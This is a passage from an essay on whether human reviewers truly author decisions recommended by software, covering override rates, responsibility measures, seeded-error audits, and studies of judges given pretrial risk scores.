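The judges' staff tell government lawyers what the judges want. Software can instead learn a reviewer's preferences from her past decisions. If it learns them well, it will recommend what she would have chosen, and she will rarely refuse. The question is whether the recommendations then express her judgment, as a revised application expresses a judge's.

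Suppose a reviewer has decided 2,000 claims for physiotherapy, and she tended to refuse long courses when a patient's notes showed recovery. If software trained on those decisions picks up that pattern, it applies her reason to new patients. But most of the recovered patients might have come from one clinic, and the software might have learned to refuse that clinic's claims. That rule would fit her record almost as well, but it would not use her reason. She might rarely override the software in either case until the clinic began to treat sicker people.

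It also matters whose choices the software learned from. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) discusses a system that predicts which treatment other doctors would have chosen for a breast cancer patient and recommends it. This replaces a judgment about what a doctor ought to do with a description of what doctors have done. The doctor using the system can't easily tell which values shaped the recommendation, and may not share them. Training it on her own past decisions wouldn't help if she had mostly approved what it suggested without reading it, because the system would then be learning from its own earlier recommendations.

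Software therefore carries a reviewer's judgment only if it has learned from decisions she really made, relies on something close to her reasons, and applies them to similar cases. Even then, it differs from the surveillance court, because the judges comment on the application in front of them, while the software predicts what the reviewer would say about a claim she hasn't considered. A man who knows his wife's taste can order the meal she would have ordered, but she hasn't chosen it until she hears what it is and agrees.

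### The recruiter and the "high performer"

A reviewer who is free to pick any option may still be comparing the options by a standard that someone else set. Luke Walton, an independent researcher, makes this point central to his account of authorship. In his preprint *The Decision No One Authored* (2026), he imagines a firm that adopts a hiring system trained on the firm's past records. The system predicts whether each applicant will be a "high performer" and returns a ranked shortlist. A recruiter reviews the list and can override it at any point, and the firm can identify who signed off on each hire.

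But nobody in the story has asked what a high performer is. The label could mean someone who stays for years, someone who produces a lot, or someone whom past managers happened to like, and each meaning would produce a different ranking. What the firm should value in a new employee was decided before the recruiter saw the list. Luke Walton concludes that she controlled the decision but did not author it.

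Zeiser similarly argues that if a recruiter, Susan, follows a tool's ranking without understanding and endorsing the values behind it, the decision is less hers. Zeiser's remedies include making those values clear enough for Susan to endorse and letting her adjust them. Luke Walton replies that being able to endorse a standard is not enough, because someone must have faced the choice and made it. A recruiter who would defend "high performer" as a standard if asked may never have considered the alternatives.

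Luke Walton names five points at which someone owes a judgment:

1. *Ends*: what the system is for, such as predicting how long people stay or how much they produce.
2. *Standards*: what counts as a good output, specified by people and not by the system itself.
3. *Verification*: what someone must check, and against what, before anything follows from the output.
4. *Acceptance*: the moment when a recommendation becomes an act, as when a ranking turns into a rejection letter.
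5. *Final form*: standing behind what goes out, including consequences that someone could have foreseen.

He holds that each is necessary, and that authorship comes in degrees. A veto mainly lets the reviewer decide whether to accept a recommendation. It gives her a reason to verify the recommendation, but she can hold a veto for years without shaping the ends or the standards.

His positive example is a physician who uses software to draft her notes on a patient's visit. She wants an accurate record, her profession supplies the standards, and she corrects the draft against what happened during the visit before signing it. The software may have produced most of the words, but he counts the note as hers because, unlike copyright law, he is not asking who produced the text. Similarly, he says that language models helped draft his own paper, while he supplied the thesis, set the standards and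 checked every claim.

Luke Walton argues that this does more than restate the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control. Walton's example is a system that sorts customer-support tickets by how likely they are to escalate. It meets both conditions because everyone accepts its definition of escalation and its operators understand what it does. But an operator who works through the tickets in that order may never have decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it. If she hasn't, she did not author the order, even though it is sensible.

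### Inherited standards

Human professionals inherit their standards too, so if inheriting a standard rules out authorship, hardly anyone has ever authored a professional decision. The physician didn't invent the standard of clinical accuracy, and a recruiter without any software would get her idea of merit from her boss, her previous jobs and her upbringing.

Luke Walton agrees that authors needn't invent their standards, but he says they must adopt them, and he treats adoption as an act. The medical profession considered and set its standards, and the physician took them on when she joined a profession that holds her to them. The firm merely bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit. Walton accepts that many institutions failed to adopt their standards in this sense long before AI, but he thinks AI makes the failure easier to commit and harder to see.

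I find this only partly convincing as a way to separate the two cases. A young doctor may have memorized her profession's standards for an exam without questioning any of them, and the firm's managers may have argued for a week about what "high performer" should mean for this job before they bought the tool. If they did, the recruiter is in much the same position as the physician. The recruiter's veto is the same either way, and she may not know whether the managers had that argument.

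A better reply may be that the physician understands the standard she inherited, so she can tell when it doesn't fit a patient and say why. The recruiter can't tell when "high performer" is the wrong test for an applicant, because she doesn't know what the system means by it. On this view, not knowing the standard undermines her authorship more than not having set it herself.

### Setting the standards once

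In the opposite case, a reviewer does all her thinking in advance. Suppose a medical director spends a month deciding which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. She gives her list to software that matches codes, and from then on signs whatever the software produces.

Luke Walton's account has conflicting implications for the director. He says people can set ends and standards once, but verification, acceptance and final form require a fresh judgment each time. The director makes no such judgments. But Walton also says a person can be answerable when she is "nowhere near the moment of action", if she authored the ends and standards that govern it.

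The answer seems to depend on how much the standards leave open. Suppose a teacher writes a multiple-choice exam and its answer key, and a machine marks 300 papers. The marks are hers even if she never sees a paper, because her key determined every mark. If she instead tells a language model to give high marks to essays that argue well, she has chosen the standard, but the model has to work out what arguing well amounts to in each essay, and that part of the marking isn't hers. The director's list is like the answer key, so long as the codes describe the patients correctly. "High performer" is much more like "argues well", because the model has to work out what it means in each case.

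Even an answer key can go wrong in a way its author didn't foresee, as when a question turns out to have two right answers. Similarly, the director may never have thought about a patient who has bone pain but none of the listed diagnoses. If she did consider such patients and decided to make no exceptions, the denial follows from her judgment. Otherwise, the patient goes without the test although nobody has judged that they should.

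Her veto could be useful here, because she could read the files and find the patients whom her list fits badly. But if she signs without reading, the veto doesn't make any of the denials hers. Only the denials that her list settled are hers, and they would be hers without a veto.

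## What an override rate shows and what it hides

A reviewer knows whether she read a file before signing it, but everyone else has to infer it from the record. If an institution logs what the software recommended and what the reviewer decided, her override rate is the easiest number to calculate. People can draw opposite conclusions from a low rate. Critics of the surveillance court took its rare refusals as a sign of rubber-stamping, but a software company could cite equally rare overrides as evidence that its recommendations are nearly always right.

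### Where overrides come from

Suppose that every recommendation is either right or wrong. (Kozlovski's organ case, in which patients A and B are both acceptable, doesn't fit this assumption.) A reviewer's overrides then consist of wrong recommendations that she catches and right ones that she refuses by mistake. How many there are depends on three quantities:

- the *error rate*, *e*, which is the share of recommendations that are wrong
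- the *catch rate*, *d*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides
- the *false override rate*, *f*, which is the share of right recommendations that she overrides

Her override rate, *r*, is

*r* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The term *e*·*d* is the share of all recommendations that are wrong and that she overrides. If the software errs 2% of the time and she catches 90% of its errors, this comes to 1.8%. The term (1 − *e*)·*f* is the share that are right and that she overrides anyway. If she overrides about 0.2% of the right ones, this adds 0.2%, which makes the override rate 2%.

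The log gives us only *r*. That leaves one equation with three unknowns, and very different reviewers can satisfy it.

### Three reviewers who override 2%

Ruth, Tom and Vera each review 1,000 recommendations to pay or deny a claim, and each overrides 20. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates an error.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
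|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Tom | 20 | about 0.4 | about 19.6 | about 39 |
| Vera | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

Ruth reads the claims. She misses two errors and adds two of her own, so four decisions are wrong, compared with 20 if the software had decided alone.

Tom refuses one claim in 50 at random without reading any of them, perhaps because he has heard his manager worries about rubber-stamping. Since nearly all the recommendations are right, nearly all his refusals are mistakes, and he roughly doubles the number of wrong decisions. In general, a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

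Vera works with much worse software. All 20 of her overrides are correct, so anyone who checked only those would think she was an excellent reviewer, but she lets 180 errors through. She may be skimming every file for the most obvious mistakes. Or she may read every tenth file thoroughly, find the 20 or so errors in those, and sign the rest unread. In that case, she has a good claim to have authored about 100 of the decisions, but no claim to the other 900.

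### What a low rate can prove

A low override rate can still prove something if we know the error rate from another source. False overrides can only add to *r*, so *r* is at least *e*·*d*. Dividing by *e* gives

*d* ≤ *r*/*e*

Suppose a reviewer overrides 1% of recommendations from software that errs 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and she overrides ten. Even if all ten were wrong, she overrode only a tenth of the errors. We can work this out from the two rates alone, but we can't tell from them whether she was careless, lacked the information to spot the errors, or saw them and was afraid to refuse.

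The bound doesn't help when the software is very accurate. If the software errs 1% of the time and the reviewer overrides 2% of its recommendations, then *r*/*e* is 200%, so she could have caught all of the errors or none. The bound is also only a maximum. Unless a reviewer overrides almost every recommendation, her override rate doesn't guarantee that she caught any errors, as Tom's shows.

This analysis requires an estimate of *e* that doesn't come from the overrides. If an institution counts each override as a software error and each approval as a success, Vera's software will appear to be 98% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. That method assumes that the reviewer catches every error and makes none, but whether the reviewer does so is what we wanted to find out.

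### Why a quota would fail

A regulator could not make a veto meaningful by requiring reviewers to use it at a fixed minimum rate, say on 5% of recommendations. A perfect reviewer would override exactly the recommendations that are wrong, so her override rate would equal the software's error rate. If the software erred 1% of the time, she would fall short of the 5% minimum. Any fixed minimum would therefore disqualify some reviewers who judge every case, and Tom could meet it by refusing a few more claims at random.

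The minimum would do harm if it were used as a quota. Ruth would have to override 50 recommendations when only 20 are wrong. Even if she caught all 20, she would also have to override 30 correct ones, leaving 30 wrong decisions instead of the 20 there would be with no reviewer. Vera could meet the quota by catching 50 errors and still miss 150. A reviewer who was three overrides short on the last day of the month would look for the three claims that were easiest to refuse, which may not be the ones with the worst recommendations.

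A change in the rate can still be a useful warning. If a reviewer's override rate falls from 8% to 1% while audits show that the software's error rate has stayed at 10%, somebody should ask her why.

### A measure of the reviewer's influence

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a more elaborate measure than the override rate. It aims to measure a person's *causal responsibility*, meaning how much they contribute to what they and a machine do together.

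The measure uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy *H* of an outcome is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has an entropy of 0.14 bits, because we can nearly always guess the result correctly. *Conditional* entropy, written *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty that remains about *Z* once we know *Y*.

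Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility for the final action *Z* as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The result is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's part. It is 0 if the machine's part determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of it. For a machine that sorts cases into two categories, with a person who always makes the final decision, Douer and Meyer simplify the formula to *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*), where *Y* is the machine's classification.

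We can apply the simple version to a reviewer with a 2% override rate. Suppose that the software recommends paying half the claims and denying the other half, and that she overrides 2% of each. The final decisions are also evenly split, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict the decision correctly 98% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits

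Her causal responsibility is therefore about 14%.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the overrides were right. If Ruth, Tom and Vera each override ten recommendations to pay and ten to deny, all three score 14%. A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could still predict the outcome.

Under the full definition, Tom can even score higher than Ruth. If Ruth reads exactly the data that the software used, and would always reach the same conclusion from the same data, then those data determine her decisions and she scores zero. Tom's random refusals can't be predicted from the data, so he still scores 14%. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to detect whether a person adds anything that the software's data don't already determine. But authorship doesn't require such an addition, since a judge can author a verdict using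 only evidence that everyone in the courtroom has heard.

A reviewer can do the job well and still get a low score. Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon operator who makes the best possible use of all the information and shares the designers' aims. In their example, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. An ideal operator would rely on such a machine most of the time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because that person may have little effect on the results.

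Influence and good judgment therefore need separate measures, which Douer and Meyer (2023) provide for single decisions in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One measure scores how reasonable an action was, given what the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. But a doctor who hasn't opened the file knows only what the software recommends. If the software is usually right, following it is reasonable, so she could score 1 for a denial she never thought about.

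Another measure in the same paper comes closer to what we need. It compares the person's final view of the case with the view they would have formed from the machine's information alone and the view they would have formed from their own. But Douer and Meyer point out that we usually see only what people do, not what they believed beforehand.

### Asking the reviewer first

One remedy is to ask the reviewer for her own judgment and her reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several known ways to make human oversight real, including requiring reviewers to judge a case before they see the recommendation and to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with it.

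Suppose Ruth opens each claim, records "pay" or "deny", sees the recommendation and makes her final decision. Her first judgment matches the recommendation in 970 of 1,000 claims. In the other 30, she keeps to her own view 20 times and changes her mind ten times. Her override rate is still 2%, but the record now includes her own judgment for each recommendation she accepts. The ten changes of mind need a closer look, since she may have deferred to the software too easily or it may have drawn her attention to something she had overlooked.

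Tom could fill in the first box without reading the claim. If the software recommends payment half the time, his guesses would match its recommendations only about half the time, which would show that he was guessing. If it recommends denial 98% of the time, he could write "deny" on every claim and appear to agree with it 98% of the time.

The second situation is close to Cigna's, where a doctor who receives a claim already knows that the software has flagged it for denial. To get an independent judgment, Cigna would have to mix in claims the software would have paid. It would also have to give doctors time to judge each claim from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to save. It could hide the recommendation on only one claim in 20, but the doctors would know which claims those were and might read them more carefully.

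### Checking the approvals

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of the reviewer's approvals for rubber-stamping. A second person randomly selects some of the recommendations she approved and decides each case afresh.

Ruth, Tom and Vera each approved 980 recommendations. On average, an audit of 100 approvals from each would find 18 wrong ones for Vera, two for Tom and none or one for Ruth. The audit would easily distinguish Vera from the other two, but it couldn't reliably distinguish Tom from Ruth, because about one time in nine it would find no errors in Tom's sample. Checking Tom's 20 overrides would distinguish him from Ruth, because nearly all of them are mistakes.

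Together, the two checks give estimates of all three unknowns in the formula, but those estimates are only as reliable as the auditor. If the Cigna doctor who heard van Terheyden's appeal had audited the first denial, the audit would have recorded the approval of that denial as correct, while the outside reviewer would have recorded it as an error.

Audits are also inefficient when errors are rare. If one approval in 500 is wrong, an auditor has to read about 500 files to find one mistake.

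### Seeded errors

An institution can test reviewers more quickly with *seeded errors*, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong and mixes in with the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, describes how to make one by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single known error. The protocol also compares a neutral condition with one in which the AI is explicitly asked for an audit. A similar comparison could help to separate human reviewers who can't spot an error from those who can but normally don't look.

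If a reviewer's catch rate is *d*, the chance that she misses all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With a catch rate of 10%, she would miss all 30 seeded errors only about 4% of the time. So if she catches none of 30, we can say with 95% confidence that her catch rate is below about 10%. For other values of *n*, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Thirty seeded errors would easily separate Ruth from Tom. She would catch about 27, and he would have a nearly 90% chance of catching none or one. The estimate is much less precise for reviewers in the middle. A reviewer who catches 15 of 30 could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 31% to 69%. The institution should also include some recommendations that it knows are right, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 30 errors.

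Airports have used seeding on a large scale for years. Nearly all the bags that security screeners X-ray are harmless, so a list of the bags they cleared looks much the same whether or not they were paying attention. Their managers face the same problem as Ruth's, though the screeners aren't reviewing a machine's recommendations.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined US airport screening in 2016. According to its report, *Aviation Security*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Managers check the results each month, and screeners who spot less than a secret target percentage must take remedial training. The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints.

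Even with that much experience, the TSA struggled to keep good records. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from the fictional items. Officials blamed new X-ray machines with the feature switched off and old machines that couldn't upload results automatically. GAO didn't report screeners' scores because it considered the data too unreliable and too sensitive. It later reported that in October 2016 the TSA had issued new procedures for collecting the results.

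### Rare errors are harder to catch

Screeners are shown fictional threats partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Similarly, a reviewer's catch rate measured when errors are common may not hold when errors are rare.

The best test of this with professionals at their normal work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, under fictitious names. The researchers spread the 100 cases over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of only 12%. All six found seven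 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the second time the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated in the laboratory.

Laboratory research suggests why it happens. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for common or rare targets. When targets were rare, people were not reliably worse at telling them from other things, but they were much more reluctant to report one. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the average. The problem may be most serious for extremely rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used data from millions of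 rounds of a phone game about airport screening, found that players were very bad at detecting them.

If reviewers behave like the searchers in these studies, better software would reduce their overrides partly because it would make fewer errors. Reviewers would also want stronger evidence before refusing a recommendation, so they would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. An institution whose override rate fell after an upgrade could easily attribute the whole drop to fewer software errors.

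### Problems with seeding

Seeding errors to measure how often a reviewer catches them also changes how often she catches them. Adding 30 errors to Ruth's 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are already wrong, would more than double the number of errors she meets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for the letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials too. Further experiments suggested that this was because the students came to expect targets more often.

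Seeded errors keep reviewers alert, which benefits an institution that seeds them permanently. If it seeds errors only during an annual test, the result will overstate how well reviewers normally catch them. It could avoid this by seeding slowly, as Evans and colleagues did. At one seed in 200 claims, a reviewer would need to review 6,000 claims to encounter 30 seeds. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The Cigna medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in a month would have gone through 6,000 in about three days.

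Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit was largely confined to targets like the ones in the extra trials. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the more often a letter appeared in the extra trials, the more those trials helped them find it. If an insurer seeds only files that name the wrong body part, its reviewers may get better at noticing wrong body parts but no better at noticing that a patient's symptoms justify an exception. Their score on the seeded files would then overstate how well they catch other errors.

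Reviewers may also recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images with fictional threats. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, the researchers found that 24% of such images had visible flaws, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also often complained that the scene made no sense, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, with a share of 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, but some of these may have been easier to catch than a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system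 serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic.

The score also depends on how hard the institution makes the seeds. The TSA may replace images that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and it reviews images that people often miss to check whether they are unrealistically hard. This is sensible for training, but a drop from 80% one year to 70% the next may reflect a change in the images. An insurer that wanted its reviewers to look good could seed only obvious mistakes.

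There are practical difficulties as well. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and numbers, attach plausible medical histories and block the test cases from any official reading. They called the process challenging, though they thought hospitals could turn it into a routine audit. An insurer would have to make sure that no real patient received a seeded denial that a reviewer had missed. Reviewers would spend part of their day on patients who don't exist, and some would resent being tested in secret. (The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part.)

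Finally, an institution can seed only errors it knows how to recognise. The firm with the "high performer" ranking could change an applicant's years of experience and see whether the recruiter notices. But it could not seed a wrong definition of "high performer", because it has never decided which definition is right.

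## Judges who receive pretrial risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge often has only a few minutes and knows little about the person. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who faced drug and gun charges in 2018. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

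In many courts, the judge first receives a *pretrial risk score*, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, often with a recommendation. This is advice in the sense used earlier, because nothing happens until the judge decides. Unlike the doctors at Cigna, these judges can choose among several outcomes, and they often go against the recommendation. That would be reassuring if the only problem with a veto were that people don't use it.

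### How a score becomes a recommendation

Many of these scores are simple sums. From March 2011 until mid-2013, Kentucky added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, 2 for earlier misdemeanor convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse and 2 for having no verified local address. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. If he also couldn't show that he had enough to live on, he scored 14, which was high risk. A court officer then telephoned the judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points behind it.

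Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, because a score alone doesn't determine what to do with a defendant. The Kentucky legislature did so in June 2011, when it recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) calls this *lenient bail*. She found that 90% of cases fell into those two groups, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

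A Kentucky judge who refused the recommendation might therefore have agreed with the score. She could accept that a defendant was a moderate risk but think that moderate-risk defendants should post bail. Such overrides come from a disagreement about policy, so we can't use them to assess how well the judge identifies risky defendants.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The highest new-arrest score led to a recommendation to detain, and any lower one led to a recommendation to release, in many cases with regular check-ins.

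| Recommendation | Share of cases | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release | about 84% | 12% |
| Detain | about 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

The judges went against more than half of the recommendations to detain, so they were not approving them automatically. They still took the recommendations into account, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

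Some of these overrides may not have been deliberate. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. A judge who set bail at $2,000, expecting him to pay it, would then appear to have overridden a recommendation to release him.

To measure the quality of the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm *at the same release rate*. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. To release the same number, the algorithm would pick the 80 with the lowest scores. If she ranks defendants as the algorithm does and is only stricter or more lenient than the official cutoff, she will release the same 80, and the same share will miss court or face a new arrest. If a larger share of her 80 miss court or are rearrested, she chose worse than the algorithm would have.

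Nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare the judge's decisions with the algorithm's, since the algorithm might have released some of them. Defendants were assigned almost at random among the judges who might have been on duty at the time, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone below a given score. For defendants below that score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released, and repeated this for a range of scores.

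About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm.

The researchers even estimate that releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people whom judges actually released. (This doesn't mean that there would have been less misconduct in total. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 132 of every 1,000 defendants missed court or faced a new arrest. With everyone free, it would have been about 147.)

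The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The standard error for the share of judges who did worse than random is 14 points, so the true share could be below half or close to all of them. The method also assumes that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct. The law there allowed them no other aim, but a judge might care much more about violence than about a missed court date. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, and with the weighting 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

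Like Ruth and Tom, the better and worse judges overrode about equally often. The difference between them wasn't just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

But unlike Tom, most of these judges probably weren't refusing at random. A judge who detains a man because he lives in another state has drawn a conclusion, even if a poor one, from a fact about him. Her overrides are good evidence that she decides for herself, though not evidence of good judgment.

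### What the better judges used

The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions, so we know roughly what information each judge had. Besides the scores, the report contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, which Angelova and colleagues call *private information*. These included a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and sometimes a court officer's note that the defendant seemed mentally ill or dangerous.

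They tested its importance by training a model to imitate the judges, using only the facts that the original algorithm had. The imitations of the better and worse judges performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges fell short of theirs. The difference between the two groups must therefore have come from something the imitations left out.

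The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people about whom the court officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. They also reacted to news of unrelated cases. After police arrested someone on pretrial release for a serious violent crime, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four work shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved.

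Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the worse ones to race. The sample is small, and the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

Some judges here do seem to notice things a program can't, which is a common argument for keeping a person in charge. But the other judges had the same extra facts and did worse for using them. A court couldn't easily restrict overrides to the good judges, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify them.

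### Agreement by coincidence

Pretrial decisions depend a great deal on which judge a defendant gets, which they shouldn't if software were really making them. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND report, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, former occupation and district helped to predict this, but half of the variation remained unexplained. The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in recidivism. The judges who followed them least were clearly deciding for themselves, but the extra detention seems to have prevented very little crime.

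Judges in New York City disagree with their assessment even more often in serious cases. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment predicts only whether people will return to court, and it recommended release on recognizance (without bail or supervision) for 88% of people.

| Charge | Recommended for release | Released, all cases | Released when recommended |
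|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% |

Goh and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether the judges considered the assessment at all, so the table doesn't establish that judges trust it in misdemeanor cases and distrust it in violent ones. Judges released 78% of defendants charged with misdemeanors. A judge who never read the assessment and released 78% of these defendants at random would still have matched about 78% of its recommendations to release. The actual match rate is only 5 points higher, and some or all of that difference could arise because the judge and the assessment both take account of a defendant's criminal record.

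Judges could therefore override 17% of recommendations in misdemeanor cases whether they weigh them carefully or never look at them. Judges who never look would have authored all their decisions without help from the software, including the ones that agree with it.

As in the mid-Atlantic city, independence didn't guarantee good judgment. New York judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release if the defendant had earlier convictions or no settled address, although the assessment had already taken both into account. In violent felony cases with a recommendation to release, they released 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The gap shrank from 17 points to 9 once the researchers allowed for other differences between the cases. The assessment itself had recommended release at nearly the same rate for both groups. (Some of the judges' departures may have been legally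 sound, because New York's statute ties the decision to return to court but also tells judges to consider a long list of other factors.)

### When a recommendation takes the blame

To tell whether a recommendation changes judges' decisions, we need to know what they would have decided without it. A 2011 change in Kentucky law came close to showing this. The legislature added recommendations to the risk levels that judges could already hear, without changing the points or the levels. A judge who knew that a defendant was a moderate risk could learn nothing more about him from hearing that the state recommended lenient bail for moderate risks. If judges used recommendations only as information about defendants, the new law should not have changed their decisions.

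Albright found that lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. She found no similar increase for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so part of the rise might have come from judges who were hearing them for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, and looking only at defendants close to the line between 13 and 14 points, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

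She also looked at people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk without being told. Their rate of lenient bail still rose from 66% by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations reduce the blame a judge can expect. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. This gives her a reason to be harsh even when she thinks the risk is small. When the state recommends release, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

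This is strong evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, but weaker evidence that they work through blame in particular. Some judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it slightly easier to agree, since refusing meant giving a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. In another version of the abstract, Albright describes recommendations more broadly as changing the cost of certain decisions, which would cover these possibilities too.

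The effect also faded. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the same law in 2018, and The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that release without having to post bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Kentucky's judges may have overridden more recommendations just because they were returning to habit, which a judge can follow with as little thought as a recommendation. A higher override rate may therefore not have meant that they were thinking more independently.

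### Who authored the agreements

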